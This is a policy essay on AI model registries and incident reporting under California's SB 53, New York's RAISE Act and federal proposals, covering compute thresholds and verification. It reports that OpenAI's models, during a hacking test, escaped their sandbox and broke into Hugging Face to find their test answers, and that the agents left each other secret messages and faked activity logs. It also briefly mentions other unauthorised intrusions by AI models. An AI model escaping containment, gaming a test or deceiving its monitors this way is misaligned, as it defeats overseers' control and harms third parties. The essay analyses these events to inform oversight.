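California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report when releasing it, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

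The office gets no list of models or developers. To find out which models the law covers, someone would have to look through the developers' websites. The law also doesn't set a level of safety that developers must meet. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it prescribes no standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

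Before SB 53, voluntary disclosure was patchy. Only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), and the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. SB 53 made some of this disclosure compulsory, and its first serious test came within seven months.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off and the models confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service they could access and then reached a machine connected to the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models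 and data sets, to look for the answers to their test. At least one of the models was not yet public. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

California's law did not reveal any of this. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

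The explanation lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which California, New York and Illinois share. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyse this definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

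KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is probably too simple, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive it. The evidence of deception also grew stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Arnold and Llerena thought the final condition, increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet, and it still is. A developer may not know whether an incident reveals such a risk until somebody investigates it, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

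Pathogen laboratories must report escapes from containment even if nobody falls ill. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report. If laboratories instead reported under a definition like California's, the government would have heard about very few of their releases in 2024. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but a state could require reports of escapes without requiring reports of every cybersecurity incident.

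Even a mandatory report might have added little, because it would have had to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified, and whether it involved internal use of a model. METR and Redwood learned much more, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

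### SB 53's first year

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

It is hard to say how well developers have complied with the rest of the law. The Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, so there is no official public count for the first year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In the main enforcement step so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack.

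Reviewers have nonetheless defended the approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. They also conclude that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs more capacity to evaluate models. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, John Bailey also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

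SB 53 was not an effective way to generate evidence over the summer. The most informative event of the year became public because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI chose to explain the intrusion. The law may have indirectly encouraged that openness, but nobody has shown that it did.

OpenAI fought the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. On November 18, Newsom published recommendations that go much further (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote both of the registry proposals described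 earlier, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

These are only recommendations, but Newsom has already signed a bill creating a California registry of AI auditors. That registry may well exist before the state has one for AI models.

### New York's register of developers

New York is the first American state to make frontier developers register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's and redefined a large developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

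From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The required contents are in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026):

- every name under which the developer does business
- its main address and any offices in New York
- its owners
- three people whom officials can contact

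A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, which means many of them would have nobody to list. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or another important fact changes. They also share the cost of running the office that administers the law. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

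The required entry contains nothing about individual models. Developers describe those in reports on their own websites, as in California. The text published by the New York State Senate requires each report to give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. They do not have to state how much compute they used to train the model, although that figure determines whether the law applies.

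The section on disclosure statements gives the office no power to refuse one that is complete and truthful. Filing is therefore a condition of doing business, but the statement is not a licence as a select agent certificate is. The office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to publish a required document, conceals an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause on these penalties mentions only large ones.

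New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline will matter less than it seems, because both states define an incident the same way. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office will publish anonymised totals from 2028.

There is no record yet of how the law works in practice. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, made that hire in September 2026. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that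 the state has not named the companies it expects to register. Developers will have to decide for themselves whether they qualify, much as pathogen holders did in 2002.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring but dropped, according to CSIS. The Illinois law starts in 2027, so it has no record yet either.

### Federal access without registration

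The federal government has chosen to examine models without registering them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a framework in which developers give a group led by the National Security Agency up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret, so outsiders do not know which models qualify or how the group assesses them.

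The framework is voluntary only in a narrow sense. On June 12 the government used an export control directive to block non-citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company's frontier models were shut down for 19 days. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them. A developer can read New York's law to work out what it requires, but under this framework it may not know in advance whether officials will want to review its model.

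Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23 with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model descriptions, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. The summary doesn't mention a registry. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

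### The case for a simple registry

Supporters of disclosure start from what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. A government that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may be too late to prevent serious harm. Collecting information lets a government act now without committing to a particular rule. Brookings similarly describes California's approach as building the "information infrastructure" for later policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Singer's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry and has since joined Anthropic.

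These general arguments for disclosure also apply to a simple registry. Registering takes developers little effort, since they already know the size of their models, the compute they used and who is responsible. A registry also lets officials look up whom to call if they learn of a dangerous flaw in a widely copied model. Canadian officials had no such record of laboratories during the SARS outbreak.

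The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case, provided the registry includes models before release. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will often use their most capable models only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. From a registry entry, officials would have learned in advance that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than its public ones. They could then have asked how the company was containing it, although the entry itself would not have prevented the breach. They would not have learned about the model from New York's register, because it lists only the company.

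New York's registry seems too simple to be informative, and a sceptic could say the same of any registry simple enough to be cheap. That objection is less persuasive against a registry that also collected information on compute, test results and security measures, which developers already have on file.

### The case against

One fear is that registration will turn into licensing. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than approval before deployment, which it says leaves room for experiment. Newsom's November recommendations would bring California much closer to requiring approval, less than a year after the law took effect. A proposed California ballot initiative described by the Legislative Analyst's Office would combine registration fees with annual certificates that a commission could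 revoke. Pathogen rules also moved toward licensing after the anthrax letters.

In both cases, though, the push for stricter rules followed an alarming event, and there is little reason to think the existing register caused it. AI law has also moved away from stricter rules. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals had failed while lighter ones passed, and as of June 2026 it thought mandatory shutdown powers had lost support. California was considering them again by November, after the breach. Developers can also face restrictions without a registry, as Anthropic did when the federal government restricted its models. A legislature worried that a registry will drift toward stricter control could bar officials from refusing a complete and truthful entry.

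A second objection is that registration burdens small companies. Franklin said his bill would let them build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". New York's law already excuses companies below a revenue threshold from registering, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. The burden could grow if thresholds fell or every state required its own form. According to SB 53's legislative findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies may need "additional legislation". The pathogen record gives some reason for concern, since some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents even though they had little to do beyond reporting.

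Developers also worry about protecting their secrets. A government database describing the most valuable models and how their owners protect them would be an obvious target for thieves. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and they keep incident reports out of public records. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but criticise states for restricting what they can share with other governments, which may be better able to act on it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials, but the public would still see only anonymised totals, much like those the select agent programme publishes. The safest way to protect the details of how a model was built is to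 leave them out of the registry, which can serve most of its purposes without them.

The most serious objection is that a registry could reassure people without making them safer. Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar objection to SB 53, which he later signed. It says California has no systematic way to verify what developers tell it and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

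SB 53 and the RAISE Act make it an offence to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so supporters can answer that published claims carry some legal weight. But the offence can be enforced only after someone discovers that a claim is false, and paperwork can be wrong without anyone lying, as Dugway's anthrax paperwork was for 12 years. The objection is really to treating a registry as proof of safety. New York could easily reduce that danger by stating beside its published list that filing is not approval and that officials have not tested the models.

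## Deciding which AI models must register and keeping the threshold current

New York's register will list companies but not their models. A registry of models needs a rule for which ones qualify, and someone has to keep that rule current. Officials can list pathogens by name because dangerous new ones are rare. New AI models appear far more often, so the rule has to be a trigger, a general test that developers can apply to their own models.

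### Four possible triggers

Lawmakers could base registration on the compute used to train a model, its results in capability tests, its developer's size or spending, or how close it comes to the best existing models.

| Trigger | What a developer knows before training | How a developer could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The planned total | Stop just below the line, or leave some computing out of the count | Models that get more capability from less training |
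| Measured capability | Only a forecast | Test less, or test badly | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Size or spending | Its own budget | Split the work between companies | Small developers with capable models |
| Closeness to the best models | A forecast, plus a guess about rivals | Hold back effort in tests | Older models that are still dangerous |

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply early. California's definition, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power, so a developer can work out whether it will be covered before the run begins.

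But compute is only a proxy for capability, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it is becoming a worse one. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, gives better answers when it uses more compute on each question, but a training threshold doesn't count that compute. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 training threshold in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed that month. Yet it scored slightly higher than the later GPT-4.5 on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines results from 38 benchmarks.

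A trigger based on capability would avoid using the proxy. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a worrying result brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Outsiders may also struggle to check the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A law could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring developers to run the same tests regardless of the results, but it would then need another trigger to decide which developers must run them.

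Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. This approach also covers risks that don't come from a single large model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or dozens of small models working together. But it would miss a small company that has an unusually efficient method or builds on another company's model.

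Under the EU's AI Act, the main test for systemic risk is already whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do. A developer cannot apply that test with confidence, because its rivals may have stronger unreleased models. The frontier also moves quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and the top ten were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Depending on the margin the law allowed, a model could drop out of the definition within months without becoming any less dangerous.

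### What a compute threshold misses today

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance benchmarks, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The disclosure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. The low figures therefore don't come from leaving out the later stages of training.

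A commenter on backslashN's post observed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold in American state laws would cover the company's best models but miss others that are nearly as capable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further and said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This claim is doubtful because, as he acknowledged, Anthropic does not know how much compute its rivals use, and because California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably have excluded the breach anyway.

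McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which laboratories keep secret for competitive reasons. A registry with a 10^26 threshold would not have corrected those estimates, because developers would not have had to register models below it. To judge whether a threshold is too high, officials need some information about the models below it. The select agent programme similarly lacks information about the strains it excludes.

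Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25. The duties would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

The investor David Sacks objected in October to a draft bill with the 10^25 figure, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the bill includes a size test like the one in Anthropic's framework, the test would largely address his objection, but it would also exempt any small developer that trained a dangerous model.

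Another proposal is to measure pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits on development. Pretraining loss alone would be a poor trigger for registration. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

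### What counts as training compute

California counts computing power from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The federal FRONTIER bill would count original training and major updates, according to PolicyRisk. Neither formula mentions synthetic data (training material that another model generates), but the recitals of the EU's AI Act do.

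Whether a model qualifies can depend on whether the operations used to generate synthetic training data count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate its training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if generating the data counts, which is above the American threshold, and 8 × 10^25 if it doesn't, which is below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases: a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, a model that keeps learning after release, and a model below the threshold whose design derives from a model above it. These cases can be resolved, but states could resolve them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to pick the most convenient interpretation. Reinforcement learning is the most important item to count. Industry observers put the training that follows pretraining at 10 to 20% of the total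 in mid-2025 and expected its share to grow.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast developers are learning to do more with the same compute. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The training method stayed the same within each family, so differences in capability came from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Frontier models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

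At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 ÷ 6²). Over the 58 months that the last select agent revision took, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 6,000 (6^(58/12)). The estimates McKernon and colleagues cite give a slower decline.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Operations needed after 58 months |
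|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| About 2.7-fold (halving every 8.5 months) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Ninefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. All these rates are very uncertain. The range for their central estimate ran from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used.

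The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and is the same for small and large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones, so savings near 10^26 operations might not continue down to 10^22. At the sixfold rate, a developer in late 2031 could match a current 10^26 model with less than a tenth of the compute GPT-3 took in 2020 (about 3 × 10^23 operations). That may well be impossible. However, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, and a developer who can imitate a stronger model may need even less compute than calculated here.

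Even at the slower rate, a fixed threshold becomes about seven times too high within two years, so lawmakers do not need to know the exact rate. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would offset about 28 months of progress at the slower rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

### A level of danger or a place at the frontier

These figures show how a threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same level of capability. A threshold meant to pick out the leading models might not have to fall, and it should rise if those models are trained with more and more compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the 10^26 figure in SB 1047 was a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, and that no research had linked it to catastrophic risk. But the bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and other severe harm, and the risk of such harm depends on what a model can do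 rather than how it ranks against other models.

The pathogen list includes organisms based on how dangerous they are, so plague stays on it even if scientists discover many worse ones. A model registry that worked the same way would eventually have to cover models that thousands of people could train. An AI office could check only a small share of those models, as Canada's inspectors do with laboratories. Registration would then be of limited use, and governments would need defences that work no matter who has the model.

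A registry could deal with this by combining the triggers:

- A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI would list every general-purpose model it uses or releases, with a full entry for those above 10^25 operations and a few lines for the rest.
- Any other developer would register a model above 10^25.
- Officials could add a model of any size if they had evidence of a listed dangerous capability, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

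A model that meets any one of these criteria should have to register, because filling in an entry costs far less than the testing and outside evaluation in Anthropic's framework. Lawmakers could still reserve the expensive duties for large companies. The entries would also give officials information they lack about models below the threshold. The 10^25 figure is only a reasonable starting point, since nobody has shown that danger begins there.

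### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Under California's definition, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that uses little compute to fine-tune somebody else's frontier model would seem to have no duties. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

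These rules sensibly exempt thousands of harmless adaptations, but they would also exempt a model like BadLlama, because removing a model's safety training takes very little compute. Under the FRONTIER bill, a new under secretary of commerce would set the criteria for modifications through regulation, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). That official would also receive registrations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), so the bill includes at least a basic register.

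An exemption like the one for diagnostic laboratories would suit most fine-tuned models. Whoever fine-tunes a model would not have to register, but would have to report the model if they removed its safeguards and distributed the result, or found that it had gained a listed capability. The original model's registration could cover unmodified copies.

Distilled models need stricter treatment, because a small one can inherit much of a larger model's ability. A registry could require an entry for any distilled model that scores close to its registered parent on tests for dangerous capabilities, whatever its training compute. A company that distils a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose it. Anthropic's framework would create channels for developers to report such copying, giving officials a source of information other than the copier.

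### What an exclusion should require

Some models will be above the threshold but plainly harmless, and their developers should be able to ask for an exclusion. The record on weakened strains suggests four requirements:

- **Evidence:** the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, both as it stands and after a serious attempt to restore them through fine-tuning.
- **Conditions:** the exclusion names one exact version, its parent model and any limits on its use.
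- **Expiry:** the exclusion ends if someone increases the model's dangerous capabilities or removes its safeguards, and it ends after a year in any case unless the developer renews it.
- **Notice:** the developer tells officials where it has published the model, so that they can reach the main hosts if they change their minds.

AI models are harder to identify than pathogens. A laboratory can sequence an unknown bacterium to find its species. A registry could identify a model by a digital fingerprint calculated from its weights, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint completely, so it would match exact copies but not modified versions.

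Withdrawing an exclusion is also much harder for open-weight models than it was for the swine fever strains, because APHIS could at least notify the strains' known holders. Anyone may have downloaded an open-weight model, and copying it takes almost no effort. Officials should therefore treat an exclusion for open weights as practically permanent, and ask for stronger evidence before release than they would for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

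A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights when people build better software around it or give it more computing power per question. The closer parallel is Malcolm Casadaban's death, which CDC linked to excess iron in his body rather than to any new virulence in the bacteria. Such changes around a model are the main reason for its exclusion to expire even if nobody has modified it.

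### Models used only inside a company

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, but some of the most capable models are never released to the public. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The model may have been specialised for internal work, as thezvi acknowledges, but it would still be relevant to a registry because automated AI research is one of the four risks that Anthropic's framework covers.

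The framework would require regular public risk reports on internal models only if they are "substantially riskier" than the ones a developer offers to customers, and the developer would decide whether they are. A registry could use a simpler rule that requires the developer to give notice when it starts a training run above the threshold, and to file an entry within two weeks of first using the model for anything except testing. A developer that deleted the model without using it could close the notice.

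Testing would need one exception, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A developer should file before testing a model with the safeguards switched off, and the entry should describe what isolates the model from the internet. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the bill after the breach.

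### Who can change the threshold now

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within about three months. The AI Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. These powers are good, but the Act sets no yearly deadline for reviewing the threshold.

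By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department's first report will have to address Anthropic's disclosure. Singer and colleagues also list which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

Federal proposals have moved towards giving an agency more power. Under a 2024 bill, the commerce secretary would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years but could not have made them, according to ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Restrepo reports that the FRONTIER bill would let officials adjust the threshold by rule. They would have to publish a proposal and take comments, the same slow procedure that officials use for select agents.

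LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency can clarify a definition that Congress has written but generally cannot override it. A statute that sets the threshold at 10^26 should therefore add "or another figure that the agency sets", so that officials can change it later.

### A faster way to update the trigger

| Part of the procedure | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
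| Who decides | An agency, within limits set by statute; the legislature can overturn the decision |
| Routine review | Once a year, with a deadline for the final decision |
| Missed deadline | The compute threshold halves automatically |
| Evidence | Registry entries, including the short ones, and independent tests; the agency publishes its reasons |
| Emergency additions | Immediate, but they expire after six months unless the agency confirms them after public comment |
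| Removal | Anyone can apply, and the agency must answer within 90 days |

The deadline has to apply to the decision, because American officials consider it enough to start a select agent review within two years. Anthropic's framework also calls for a review at least once a year, but does not say what happens if the agency is late. Halving the threshold whenever the agency misses the deadline would give officials a reason to finish on time. This is a cautious default, since even the slower estimate has the compute requirement falling by more than half each year. Start-ups may object that they would eventually have to register, but the agency could prevent that by publishing a decision to keep the threshold unchanged.

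Another option is to let the whole trigger expire unless officials renew it. That would put more pressure on them, but a missed deadline would leave the country with no registry. It makes more sense for emergency additions to expire. If an AI agency acts as quickly as CDC did on hybrid coronaviruses, it should also have to include a definition that developers can apply from the first day.

Officials also need a way to tell when the yearly review is too slow. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with a realistic amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it raised false alarms in an average of 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The test is accurate enough to justify an early review, but not to move the threshold automatically.

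Removing models from the registry needs as much attention as adding them, because a registry that only grows will fill up with obsolete models. Officials could close a model's entry once it was more than a year behind the best models and tests showed it had none of the listed capabilities. Its developer should still have to report serious incidents, so that officials don't lose that information, as they did when *Brucella* came off the pathogen list.

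## Checking and enforcing an AI registry

A registry with a well-chosen threshold can still contain false entries or omit the models that matter most. Officials can check an entry by looking for evidence that it is true, but to find missing models they have to look for evidence of models and then check whether each one is registered. Both tasks are harder than in a pathogen laboratory, because an inspector who opens a company's file store may need the company's engineers to explain the contents.

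### Where the evidence could come from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Facts that nobody outside the company has | Anything the developer hides or hasn't noticed |
| Compute-provider records | Heavy chip use by a customer with no entry | What the customer did with the chips |
| Independent audit | Reported figures that don't match the company's records | Models and records outside the auditor's sample |
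| Government testing | Capabilities that the developer understated | Models the developer doesn't submit |
| On-site access | Unreleased models in use, and gaps between written procedures and practice | Work at sites the inspectors don't visit |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Mistakes that no employee has noticed |

Self-reports can be quite candid. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. Until the company noticed the gap, even an honest filing about those filters would have been wrong.

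Officials can use a compute provider's records to calculate the most computation a customer could have used for training. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. Together the chips could have performed at most about 10^26 operations (20,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million seconds). Training uses only part of a chip's capacity, so at 40% the total would be about 4 × 10^25. If the developer had registered nothing, officials would have good reason to ask what it had done with the chips. But they could not tell from the records alone whether it had run one large training run or hundreds of small experiments. A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider, so an auditor would have to compare its usage logs with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

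Government testers can check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but if they fail to elicit it, that doesn't prove that nobody could. Testing also carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Whistleblowers are the best source for learning that a company is hiding a model from officials, because the company usually can't hide it from the people who trained it. But the team behind an unreleased model may be so small that managers could guess who reported it. Frequent routine inspections would help protect whistleblowers, since officials could follow up on a tip during a visit the company already expected.

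### RAND's comparison of security rules

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American schemes that make organisations protect dangerous materials or sensitive data, to find lessons for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. They count seven schemes, but their overview lists eight, covering: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, other defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They did not include pathogen regulation, so any findings that agree with the select agent record are separate evidence.

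The RAND team also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked for AI companies at the time. The team found too little public data on security performance to say which scheme protects best, so its conclusions are mostly about what gets organisations to comply.

It identified four elements that a scheme needs:

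- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning the authority, resources and expertise to run it
- security requirements that set out what organisations must protect and how well
- compliance verification, such as audits, inspections and required reports
- enforcement mechanisms, such as fines and the loss of a licence or contract

The evidence is strongest on verification. The health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess their own protection of medical records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations. Defence contractors had also vouched for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login. The Department of Defense now requires many contractors to get outside assessments.

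Outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools that check payment-card security missed known weaknesses, and companies received certificates anyway. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The law behind the chemical plant scheme expired in 2023, so the agency that ran the scheme can no longer enforce it.

Mitch and colleagues then sketch three possible schemes for AI developers, the strictest of which the government would enforce. It would work in five steps:

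1. The developer registers its model and assesses itself, reporting the estimated training compute, the type of model and where the computing power came from.
2. The agency assigns the developer to a risk tier.
3. The developer submits a security plan.
4. The agency reviews the plan and inspects the developer before approving it.
5. The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and files quarterly risk reports, and the agency continues to audit it.

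Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and check whether staff follow the plan. Government hackers would try to break into some companies' systems. Because the agency would have to approve the plan, this scheme is closer to the select agent programme than to a simple registry, but a registry could adopt the inspections without requiring approval.

A developer reaches the top tier only by using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so an efficient developer could build very capable models and still avoid the most thorough inspections. It would be safer if the tiers also depended on a developer's size and its models' measured capabilities.

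### What METR learned with more access

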